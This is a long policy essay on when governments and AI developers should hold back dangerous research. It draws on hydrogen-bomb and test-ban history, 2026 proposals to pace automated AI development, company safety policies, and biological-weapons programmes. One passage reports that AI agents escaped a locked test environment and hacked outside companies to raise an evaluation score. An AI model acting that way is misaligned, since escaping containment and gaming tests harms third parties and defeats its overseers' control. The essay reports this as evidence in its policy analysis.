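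*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. A firm stops more readily if it knows its rival will see it stop. If news of a stop arrives late, each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones because they concern a different kind of information. A government that learns its rival is close can decide to speed up, but it can stop more safely if it knows the rival has stopped. A government could therefore have good reason to keep its best test results private while letting its rival check whether the government is training a new model.

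Feasibility research also removes doubt about whether anyone can succeed, and that doubt may discourage racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that could either pause or race to superintelligence at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When they moderately increased the uncertainty about the technology, pausing became rational under a wider range of conditions. They describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the model it seems to work mainly as uncertainty about who would win. The result is therefore stronger evidence that indecisive races are safer than it is that governments should avoid finding out what is feasible.

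### When the most optimistic decides

If many laboratories or governments can act alone, the one with the most favourable opinion of a project decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too many harmful projects even if everyone is unselfish and unbiased. If each of N agents has a chance p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and their errors are independent, then:

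chance that somebody goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In one of the paper's examples, the project's true value is −1, and each agent's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Then p is about 16 per cent, and the chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four agents and 82 per cent with ten.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents in this position should share their reasoning, defer to others, or require a higher estimate of a project's value before acting alone. An agent can set that threshold by imagining that all the others have assessed the project and decided against it. In one version of their model, an agent should act on any estimate above zero if it is the only agent, but should wait for an estimate above 1 if it is one of four.

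Their example of Joseph Rotblat is weaker than they suggest. They write that he "unilaterally triggered" the British atomic bomb project by confiding in colleagues after war broke out. But George Thomson had already decided to warn the British government in the spring of 1939, and Frisch and Peierls made their own case in 1940, so Britain would probably have started without Rotblat. Joliot is a better example, since his decision to publish in 1939 was enough to defeat Szilard's plan for secrecy.

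The same problem can stop good projects, because one country can block a treaty that needs everyone's agreement. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone. A cautious majority can be wrong too, particularly if its members rely on the same evidence, as the CIA's analysts did when they underestimated Soviet uranium.

In the small model, r rises with the number of possible rivals. If four independent rivals each have a 12 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40 per cent. A government may then decide that its own restraint is pointless because somebody will develop the capability anyway. If all five governments reason this way, they bring about the outcome they predicted by abandoning restraint.

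### Inputs that nobody can measure

The small model has one rival, one decision and no dates, so a rival that arrives a month later counts the same as one that arrives ten years later. It also treats the rival's behaviour as a fixed number, although the rival is weighing the same choice. The race models include that choice but simplify other things. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, two identical players learn to make AI safe at a rate neither can change. None of these models includes an official whose agency would grow if the research went ahead.

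Some of the inputs are also impossible to measure. Experts can give odds on f, and research may eventually show whether the capability was feasible. But that result is a poor check on the experts if a different design from the one they assessed turns out to work, as happened with the hydrogen bomb. To measure s, someone would have to know what the rival would have done otherwise, and historians still can't say that about Stalin.

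L, M and N put lives, freedom and national power on a single scale, so choosing their values is partly a moral judgement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum avoided some of this difficulty by relying only on the order of their payoffs. Order isn't enough in the small model, because losses of 100, 50 and 10 favour research, while losses of 60, 50 and 10 favour abstaining even though their order is the same.

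An adviser can often work with a break-even point instead. In the original example, officials only need to judge whether s is above 0.25. They don't need to know whether it is 0.1 or 0.2, because research is better in both cases.

This method is least helpful when the worst outcome is enormous. Suppose the capability carries a one in a thousand chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 10,000, whoever has it. This adds 10 to L, M and N, and with s at 0.1, abstaining and researching have the same expected loss of 22. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected loss is 40 for abstaining and 67 for researching, because only abstaining leaves a chance that nobody will get a capability that is feasible. The decision depends on whether the risk is above or below one in a thousand, and no experiment that anyone would be willing to run could show which.

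## Choosing a form of restraint

A government that can't determine the odds of catastrophe by experiment may still have options between full research and none. There are at least four such forms of restraint, and they differ in how much the government has to know about its rival.

| Form | What it must be able to observe | If the rival goes ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral restraint | Nothing | It relies on existing defences, or changes its mind and starts late |
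| Conditional restraint | Whatever the rival promised not to do | Its own commitment lapses |
| A ban on one detectable step | Only that step | It may take the step too, starting from wherever permitted work has brought it |
| A delay with a review date | Enough, by that date, to decide again | It has lost no more than the length of the delay |

Unilateral restraint requires no promise from a rival, so the rival has no agreement to break. It suits a capability that a country can do without even if its rival has it. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 partly for this reason, and most of the General Advisory Committee thought the same about the hydrogen bomb.

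Conditional restraint is harder to keep up. A promise not to work on a weapon covers notebooks and conversations that no outsider can see, so suspicion alone may end it. A ban on one visible step avoids this by leaving the invisible work legal. If the rival breaks such a ban, its advantage lasts for:

head start = time to notice the breach + time to repeat the step ourselves

During that time, the honest side's existing weapons have to be good enough. That side can shorten the wait by continuing permitted work, but the closer both sides get to being ready, the more each may fear that the other is about to break the ban.

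A delay requires the least sacrifice, but somebody has to decide beforehand what happens if there is no agreement on the review date. If work resumes automatically, the laboratories will spend the delay preparing to restart.

### The Fermi-Rabi pledge as a test ban

Fermi and Rabi wanted nations to pledge not to proceed with the "development or construction" of hydrogen bombs, but they expected to detect a breach only if a bomb was tested. The test ban that Bundy describes in The New York Review of Books leaves out work short of a test, which nobody could check. He thought one more discussion might have turned the pledge into the ban, since the remaining work was "analysis and draftsmanship".

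The larger difference between the pledge and the ban was in how they treated research. An American official who learned of a secret Soviet design team would have had to decide whether Moscow had broken the pledge, but the ban would have let Soviet physicists and Teller do as much theory as they liked. Fermi and Rabi had called even the knowledge of how to build the weapon a danger to humanity, so the ban would have allowed work they considered dangerous. It would also have given the bomb's supporters part of what they wanted, faster research, which is why Bundy thought it might have divided people less.

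The ban would have worked best against very large explosions, and smaller ones would have caused arguments. King, the 500-kiloton fission bomb, would have been legal. The booster, which burns a little fusion fuel, would have needed its own rule. Negotiators would also have had to decide whether a device like the Soviet one of August 1953, which got part of its energy from fusion, relied too heavily on fusion to be allowed.

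Bundy stresses that the opportunity was brief, because a test ban could keep hydrogen bombs out of the world only if it took effect before anyone had one. Writing in 1982, he favoured a ban on all nuclear tests and accepted that it would require on-site inspectors. A 1949 ban on hydrogen bomb tests would not have needed them, because it would have required detecting only one kind of explosion, which nobody had yet set off.

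### The panel of 1952

In April 1952, with the Ivy Mike test planned for 1 November, Acheson set up a Panel of Consultants to advise the State Department on disarmament. Its members were Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, and two former State Department officials, John Dickey and Joseph Johnson. Bundy, then teaching at Harvard, became its secretary.

According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush suggested on 6 May that each country promise not to test an "H" bomb, though he offered this as an illustration rather than a firm proposal. The United States could then find out, without inspecting Soviet territory, whether the Soviet Union had kept its promise. John Ferguson, a department official, was doubtful because the United States had always insisted that disclosure and inspection come first. If it signed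 an agreement without them, people might conclude that they weren't essential. Ferguson was using the demand for inspection, which was meant to make agreements safe, to argue against an agreement that might have been safe without it.

Dulles had two suggestions of his own. Each country could open one factory to neutral inspectors or invite the other to watch its next atomic test. The meeting agreed that all three ideas deserved careful study. In private that day, the panel made Oppenheimer its chairman and widened its remit, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Files* (1952). It would first ask whether serious work on disarmament could do anything for American security, and Oppenheimer thought the answer might be no.

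Later in May, the members agreed to propose postponing the test. They argued that a success would prove to Soviet scientists that the bomb was possible and give Moscow an urgent reason to match it, and that the fallout might contain clues to the design. The United States and its allies also had more targets suited to such a weapon than the Soviet bloc did. America's lead in fission bombs meant it could safely wait. Bush added that an outgoing president shouldn't leave his successor a more dangerous world by holding the test a few days before the election.

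Paul Nitze argued to Acheson that the panel was wrong. He expected the Soviet Union to use a ban to catch up and then break it. He doubted that the United States would always be able to detect tests from outside, and was sure Moscow would refuse inspectors. He also hoped that an American hydrogen bomb might frighten Moscow into a disarmament agreement.

Nitze's first argument is the most serious, because any ban on testing favors the side that is behind. But by the autumn of 1952 the United States had a device nearly ready to fire. If it had kept that device in reserve, it could probably have answered a Soviet test within months, leaving the Soviets only a short head start. His last argument proved wrong, because the test did not frighten anyone into an agreement.

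According to a record of 5 September in the Truman Library (1952), Oppenheimer and Dickey wanted to ask Acheson whether the panel should report at all, because the Alsop brothers or someone like them might get hold of the report. The panel did submit a paper at about that time. At a National Security Council meeting in October, Acheson and Defense Secretary Robert Lovett quickly dismissed it, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers on the subject. The paper never reached Truman.

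Hans Bethe wanted a postponement too, but only because of the election. Truman would also have liked to wait until the voting was over. Galison and Bernstein report that the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers judged even a brief delay too wasteful, so the government instead tried but failed to keep the test out of the news.

By then the panel had almost no allies. Henry Smyth, who had voted against the bomb in 1949, was suggesting ways to exploit the test for psychological effect, and Acheson and the military leaders wanted the political power they expected the weapon to bring. The panel also made its proposal after the government had built the device and sent people to the Pacific to fire it. The government would have given up almost nothing by postponing in 1950, but now postponement looked like wasting a success.

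Historians disagree about how much was lost. Galison and Bernstein point to the 20 months between the American Bravo test of March 1954 and the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb. Herbert York took that gap as evidence that the United States might have missed a chance to head off the race. David Holloway, who has studied the Soviet programme, thinks Moscow was unlikely to have accepted a ban. The Soviet dates support Holloway, because a ban in November 1952 would have required Stalin to stop his physicists when they were less than a year from testing a device of their own.

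But Stalin died in March 1953, so a delay of six months would have left the decision to Eisenhower and a new Soviet leadership. Eisenhower considered a moratorium in May 1954, when he complained that the world thought Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In June he reluctantly gave up the idea because the defence secretary, the Joint Chiefs and Strauss opposed it. So even a sympathetic president might not have been enough, although by 1954 both countries had tested and a moratorium could have prevented less. The chance of agreement in 1952 was probably small, but the United States could have tried for it at little risk.

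### What it took to detect a test in 1958

Six years later, a working group under the President's Science Advisory Committee (1958) studied in detail whether the United States could monitor a halt to all nuclear tests. Bethe chaired it, and York was a member. The group considered only whether each country could detect the other's tests and what each would lose technically by stopping, not whether a halt was desirable.

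Its members judged that the existing American network wasn't good enough. It had been designed to watch the Soviet Union, and in remote parts of the world it might miss explosions of a few hundred kilotons, possibly even a megaton. This would have mattered for a thermonuclear ban in 1952, because the Soviet Union could hardly have hidden a test as large as Mike but might have hidden a smaller one far from home.

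An adequate system for detecting nuclear tests would take about two years to build. It would need about 70 stations inside the Soviet Union and China, mobile teams with the right to go immediately to any suspicious site, and some flights over both countries. The stations would detect shock waves in the ground and the air, as well as electromagnetic signals. Confirming that an explosion was nuclear would also require collecting debris. Even then, the system would miss some small underground tests.

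The group distinguished between detecting every test and deterring a government from trying one. Even if each secret test had a 30 per cent chance of being detected, independently of the others, a country that needed five tests would have an 83 per cent chance of being caught at least once. The group concluded that, except at small yields, the Soviet Union could not significantly improve its weapons through secret tests without great risk. The CIA's member recorded separate views on this point. American intelligence had estimated in 1957 that Moscow would probably denounce the moratorium openly and blame the West if it badly needed to test and detection was likely.

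If laboratory staff thought a halt was temporary, they would keep working and build up a stock of untested ideas. If they thought it was permanent, the weapons groups "would certainly deteriorate rapidly". A government therefore has to choose between a halt it can easily reverse and one that ends the work.

According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the Soviet Union announced at the end of March that it was stopping its tests unilaterally, which put Washington under great political pressure. That summer, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 posts across a wider area could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other nuclear powers did too. All three hurried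 through a last series of tests and then stopped.

The moratorium outlasted its first year, but the negotiators could not agree on how to make it permanent. New American data wrongly suggested that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Secretary of State Christian Herter would have accepted an imperfect system that made cheating risky, while conservative senators insisted on a perfect one. The United States first wanted about 20 inspections a year, then eight to ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five. Khrushchev would not go above three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

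*Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy, August 8* (1961) reported that the Joint Chiefs wanted to resume testing at once. A scientific panel's argument implied that a temporary delay would not be critical. Bundy also complained that soldiers assessing a new weapon tended to think about what their own side could do with more tests and to play down what the enemy could do. Khrushchev ended the moratorium on 1 September, during the Berlin crisis. He did so openly, much as the 1957 intelligence estimate had predicted. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

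The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, where they were easiest to detect. It greatly reduced fallout, but the superpowers moved their tests underground and continued the arms race. A ban on a detectable step restrains the development of a weapon only if nobody can build the weapon without taking that step. The first hydrogen bomb required a detectable test, but its successors did not.

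### Looking for a detectable step in AI

The closest AI equivalent to a bomb test is a large training run, but it produces no fallout for outsiders to detect. Satellite images can show a big data centre and its power supply, but not whether the machines inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors with access to the computers' records could probably tell the difference. A limit on the size of training runs would still miss much of the progress from post-training. Runs below the limit would also produce stronger models each year as methods improve.

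Chips are easier to count because few factories can make the most advanced ones. But a limit on new chips would take years to have much effect, since the United States alone already has millions. It would also hold back hospitals and banks along with the developers that worry people.

The third candidate is the use of AI models to build their successors. This is the step to ban if the main fear is that AI will improve faster than anyone can control, but it is the hardest to detect because it consists mostly of programming and experiments on a company's own computers. It also has no clear beginning, because models already write most of the code at the leading companies. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR took nearly four months to reach a tentative judgement about it.

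A delay in noticing a breach matters more with AI than it did with bombs. At the rate of progress METR reported in November, a rival that cheated for six months while everyone else paused could have AI that handles tasks about three times as long. A workable agreement would probably have to combine the three candidates, with chip counts to locate the large data centres, inspectors to check what they are training, and evaluators inside the companies to watch for automated research. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements, but that would be useful only if both sides trusted the AI.

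### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

On 28 July 2026 a group of AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Dario Amodei, and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) put the number above 1,200 a day later. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their reason was that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

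Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treats this as a Prisoner's Dilemma among the companies. A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. So a company can pause alone after a serious enough incident. It is much harder to do so for a danger that hasn't yet appeared, and for as long as it takes to solve it.

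In September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further than the employees. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to agree immediately among themselves on a pacing framework, and to keep to it until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress in capabilities. This would be conditional restraint without government enforcement. The lawmakers are right that companies could start sooner than Congress could pass a law. But a company that suspected a competitor of cheating would have no obvious way to check, and competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law.

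Within weeks, chatbot subscribers had sued four AI companies, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). They claimed that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that they needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing test results. But an agreement on when to train the next model restricts competition much more directly, and companies would be safer legally if a law required the delay.

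Amodei proposed such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block a risky training run. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

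The wait is a delay with a review date. It comes at the step that outsiders find hardest to see, so the plan depends on the evaluators inside the developer. A developer that waited while its rivals did not would fall moderately behind. At the rate of progress METR reports, the length of task a model can do grows by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in 60 to 90 days. That is an upper estimate of the lost ground, because the developer could keep improving its models by other means during the wait. It is much less certain that three months is long enough to find a hidden fault in a model, since evaluators have needed longer to reach weaker conclusions about existing models.

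According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Amodei runs one of those companies, and large firms can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones can, so the suspicion is reasonable. Readers can check it against the text of a bill. If the duties apply only to the few developers with the most capable models, they fall mainly on the companies asking for them, but if they also apply to challengers with weaker models, Sacks has a strong case. The plan is also weak because an American law would not bind Chinese developers, so Washington would have to accept losing some of its lead or persuade Beijing to adopt a similar wait.

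Britain wants to begin with principles that many countries can accept. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". Governments would commit to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. But human oversight is as hard to verify as the promise not to develop a hydrogen bomb was in 1949. Disclosure and independent checks are more promising, because other countries could see whether a government had published its incident reports and admitted inspectors.

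### When rivals do not pause

Companies have become less willing to promise to stop alone. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped the unconditional form of that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider delaying if it both led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports.

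OpenAI had made a similar exception in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge that it was relaxing its requirements, and judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully add to the danger. Google DeepMind, in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, warned that some precautions do much less good if other developers don't take them too.

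These companies are right that one developer's pause may achieve little if the others carry on. But each clause depends on a company's judgement of its competitors, made under commercial pressure and with poor information. Anthropic's condition is also hard to meet in a close race, since several companies can sincerely believe that somebody else is ahead. The clauses would be more useful if each company also said what it would do if its rivals did pause. A promise to match a verified pause would require nothing of a company until a rival paused, and it would give the first company to pause a reason to expect others to follow.

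### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic has, on its own, held to one set of limits, although they cover how customers use its models and not whether it builds them. Early in 2026 it refused to let the US military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would not accept such restrictions and designated the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist the same pressure. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

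Each side has so far won one ruling. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing on 13 October, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

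Under the majority's reasoning, the government may treat a developer's continued influence over its models as a threat, but a developer that gives up that influence can't enforce its limits and has to trust its customer to follow them. Anthropic's refusal kept its models out of uses it opposed, though it did the company considerable harm, and it could not keep the military from buying another company's models. If OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same terms, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits or do without the most capable American models.

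## Research meant for defence: biological weapons, altered viruses and mirror life

A government that gives up a weapon still has to protect people against anyone who keeps it. Vaccines and detectors need testing, and the most convincing test uses the enemy's weapon or a copy of it. Growing a germ to test a vaccine is much the same work as growing it to fill a bomb, so outsiders have to guess the work's purpose even if they see it.

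### The American renunciation of 1969

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War when President Nixon's officials reviewed the programme in 1969. On 30 October they met at the White House under Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), list three options: the country could keep its full range of biological weapons, keep only those meant to make people temporarily ill, or keep only research.

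Kissinger summed up the case against the lethal weapons. If the United States were attacked with germs, it would take time to notice and more time to reply in kind, and would then have to wait for the enemy to fall ill. It could retaliate with nuclear weapons instead. Most of the General Advisory Committee had made a similar argument against the Super, that the country could retaliate with the weapons it already had. The case was stronger in 1969 because germs were a worse means of retaliation than nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted the full range. Their representative, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, worried that a strict nuclear arms agreement might leave the United States facing Soviet germs that it couldn't match.

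The President's Science Advisory Committee had recommended giving the weapons up, as had Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist quoted in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. Meselson argued that biological weapons could give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale, and that it was not in a rich nuclear power's interest to show them how. This was an argument about the spur effect, and the officials accepted its main premise. When Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, everyone agreed that they could.

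They had more trouble deciding what research to keep. Vannoy said the country needed offensive weapons to test its defences. Kissinger asked whether this meant there was no point in purely defensive research, and Vannoy said it did. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, suggested leaving out engineering development, and Edward Proctor of the CIA suggested leaving out preparations for mass production. Both proposals would have limited how quickly the country could produce weapons, but not what its scientists could learn.

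On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons and confine its research to defensive measures "such as immunization and safety measures". A secret order issued the same day, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), also allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of biological agents where that was necessary to work out what defences the country needed. Nobody defined how much of this research was necessary. This allowance gave Vannoy part of what he wanted, and officials relied on the same reasoning thirty years later.

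### The Soviet programme after the 1972 convention

Nixon's restraint was unilateral, and it helped bring about a treaty. Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) explains that American and Soviet negotiators then removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

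At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work went on at Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian. Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran 40 to 50 facilities. Some were ready to produce thousands of tons of agents within a year if the government expected a major war.

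The outside world had one large clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed roughly a hundred civilians. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. He described a network of secret laboratories employing several thousand scientists and technicians, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001).

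Exposure did not end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed and promised to abolish it, but left the same military officials in charge. Russia agreed that September to open its military biological facilities, then dragged out the negotiations until they collapsed in 1996. When Leitenberg wrote in 2014, three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and nobody abroad knew whether the offensive work had stopped.

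This history is strong evidence against the hope that a rival will follow a good example, which Acheson had already doubted in 1949. But Soviet leaders may not have believed that the United States had shown any restraint. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

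Leitenberg calls the scheme "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes that it did not affect the Soviet decision. He interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, and found no mention of the deception in Central Committee papers. The interviews are better evidence, because the papers date from 1986 to 1992 and tell us little about what the leadership believed in 1971. The Soviet programme had also begun in 1928, when no other country had one, so it would probably have continued without the deception.

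This doesn't mean the United States should have kept its weapons. Soviet delivery systems could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska, and the United States could have responded to an attack on an ally with nuclear weapons. European countries and China were the likely targets, but an American programme would not obviously have protected them, and it might have helped the Soviet programme. Leitenberg found that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 had a forerunner in the American programme before 1969, and that the Soviet Union had apparently copied American munitions from carelessly published reports.

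The Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspections did more damage than Nixon's decision to end the US offensive programme. For nearly eighteen years, the Soviet Union ran the world's largest biological weapons programme despite having promised to have none, and no one outside the country could prove it. A government that relies on such a promise needs defences that will work if the promise is false.

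### Copying an enemy's weapon to study it

After the defectors talked, American officials realised how little they knew about weapons their own country had stopped making. In the late 1990s some of them turned to threat-assessment research, which means studying or making a weapon or agent to learn what an enemy could do with it. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published in the New York Times on 4 September, revealed three secret projects.

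| Project | Agency | What it made or planned | What officials wanted to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | CIA | A model of a small Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse | How well the bomb would spread germs |
| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | A small germ factory built from equipment on open sale | How easily a terrorist or hostile state could build one |
| Part of Project Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | A copy of an altered anthrax strain reported by Russian scientists | Whether the American vaccine would still work |

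The first two projects used harmless substitutes for germs. The third was still a plan.

Under Article I of the convention, governments may not make or keep biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. A small amount of anthrax for testing a vaccine can therefore be legal. The article also bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", with no exception for protection. CIA lawyers argued that a model bomb built for defence was not for hostile purposes. A State Department official replied that the ban covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it. Rosenberg (2003) agreed in *Defending Against Biodefence*, reading "designed to use" as a description of the device rather than its owner's intentions.

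The strict reading seems better, because the treaty's drafters wrote an exception for agents but not for weapons. It is also more practical, because a foreign inspector can examine a bomb without having to judge why it was built. However, James Leonard, the American diplomat who had led the negotiations for the treaty, called the research, as reporters described it to him, "foolish, but not illegal". He thought such experiments could be justified if governments did them openly.

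The anthrax plan shows the case for threat-assessment research at its strongest. Russian scientists had published a paper reporting that their strain resisted Russia's vaccine, at least in hamsters. The Pentagon had just decided to vaccinate American soldiers with a different vaccine. It asked Russia for a sample of the strain, which Russia repeatedly promised but didn't send. A test would have shown whether the Pentagon's vaccine worked against a strain that already existed, and if it didn't, the Pentagon would have had a reason to improve the vaccine. There was still a less provocative way to get the answer, since the Russian laboratory had applied in August 2001 for a licence to export the strain, according to an update to the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001).

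Petro and Carus (2005) argue in *Biological threat characterization research* that laboratory evidence about which threats are real would help governments spend their limited defence budgets well. Governments have to divide this money among many possible threats, usually with incomplete intelligence. Building Clear Vision's bomb is harder to defend on these grounds. Rosenberg couldn't see how data on one bomb would change the response to an attack, since planners should assume the worst anyway.

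Other critics expected the research to create new dangers. In *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004), Tucker argued that American scientists who invent a new pathogen to prepare for it are probably preparing for the wrong one, because they assume an enemy would solve the problem the way they did. Compton made the same kind of mistake about German physicists in 1942. As far as the public record showed, terrorists' efforts were crude and limited to well-known agents, and anything a defence laboratory invented might give them a better weapon.

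Tucker thought trusted insiders were a more likely source of such a leak than burglars. He had in mind the first deadly anthrax attack in the United States, in the autumn of 2001, when somebody posted spores to journalists and senators and five people died. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins killed himself before he was charged, and a scientific panel found in 2011 that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

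The critics' other objection was that rivals can't tell defensive work from preparation for an attack. Officials told Miller and colleagues that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had combined a model bomb, a germ factory and a stronger strain of anthrax. At the Pentagon briefing on the day of the disclosure, the spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, insisted that American work on the anthrax strain would comply with the treaty. A reporter then asked whether the United States considered Russia's own work on the same strain legal. Clarke said only that the government was concerned about the spread of such weapons.

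Secrecy made this much worse. The United States had left the projects out of the annual declarations that members of the convention exchange to build confidence. President Clinton was never briefed on them, and the Pentagon did not tell the White House about its factory. In July 2001 the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement that would have opened such sites to inspection, and officials told the Times that protecting the projects was a significant reason. Clarke denied this, but she also said the disclosure had not revealed enough detail to do any harm. The government could therefore have declared from the start that the projects existed and withheld only the details.

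The attacks of September and October 2001 ended any prospect of scaling the work back. Civilian biodefence spending rose from $414 million in 2001 to a requested $7.6 billion for 2005. The government founded a new centre for threat assessment, and *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019) reports that the government originally meant to classify all the centre's work. One of the programme's managers, Colonel Gerald Parker, promised that staff would not make germs more dangerous for "what-if" studies, though they might copy a change if validated information showed that somebody else had already made it.

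Parker's rule is sensible. It would permit the anthrax test and forbid inventing new threats. But a rival would have to trust that the United States was following it, so Tucker wanted the United States to declare every project and do some of the work jointly with other countries. Rivals would find a foreign scientist in the laboratory more convincing than a promise from the Pentagon. AI developers who train a model to be as dangerous as possible in order to test it could do the same, with outside evaluators in place of the foreign scientist.

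### The altered flu viruses

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers usually use as a model for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another, and some virologists doubted that it could ever spread easily between people. The experiments were therefore feasibility research into a threat that might arise naturally, but fully demonstrating the threat meant making a virus that might start a pandemic if it escaped.

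The threat was natural, so defensive research could not provoke it as it might provoke a rival, but people could still copy the work or have an accident with it. The US government, which had helped pay for both studies, consulted its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals *Nature* and *Science* publish the general findings without the methods. The following month, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting about a year.

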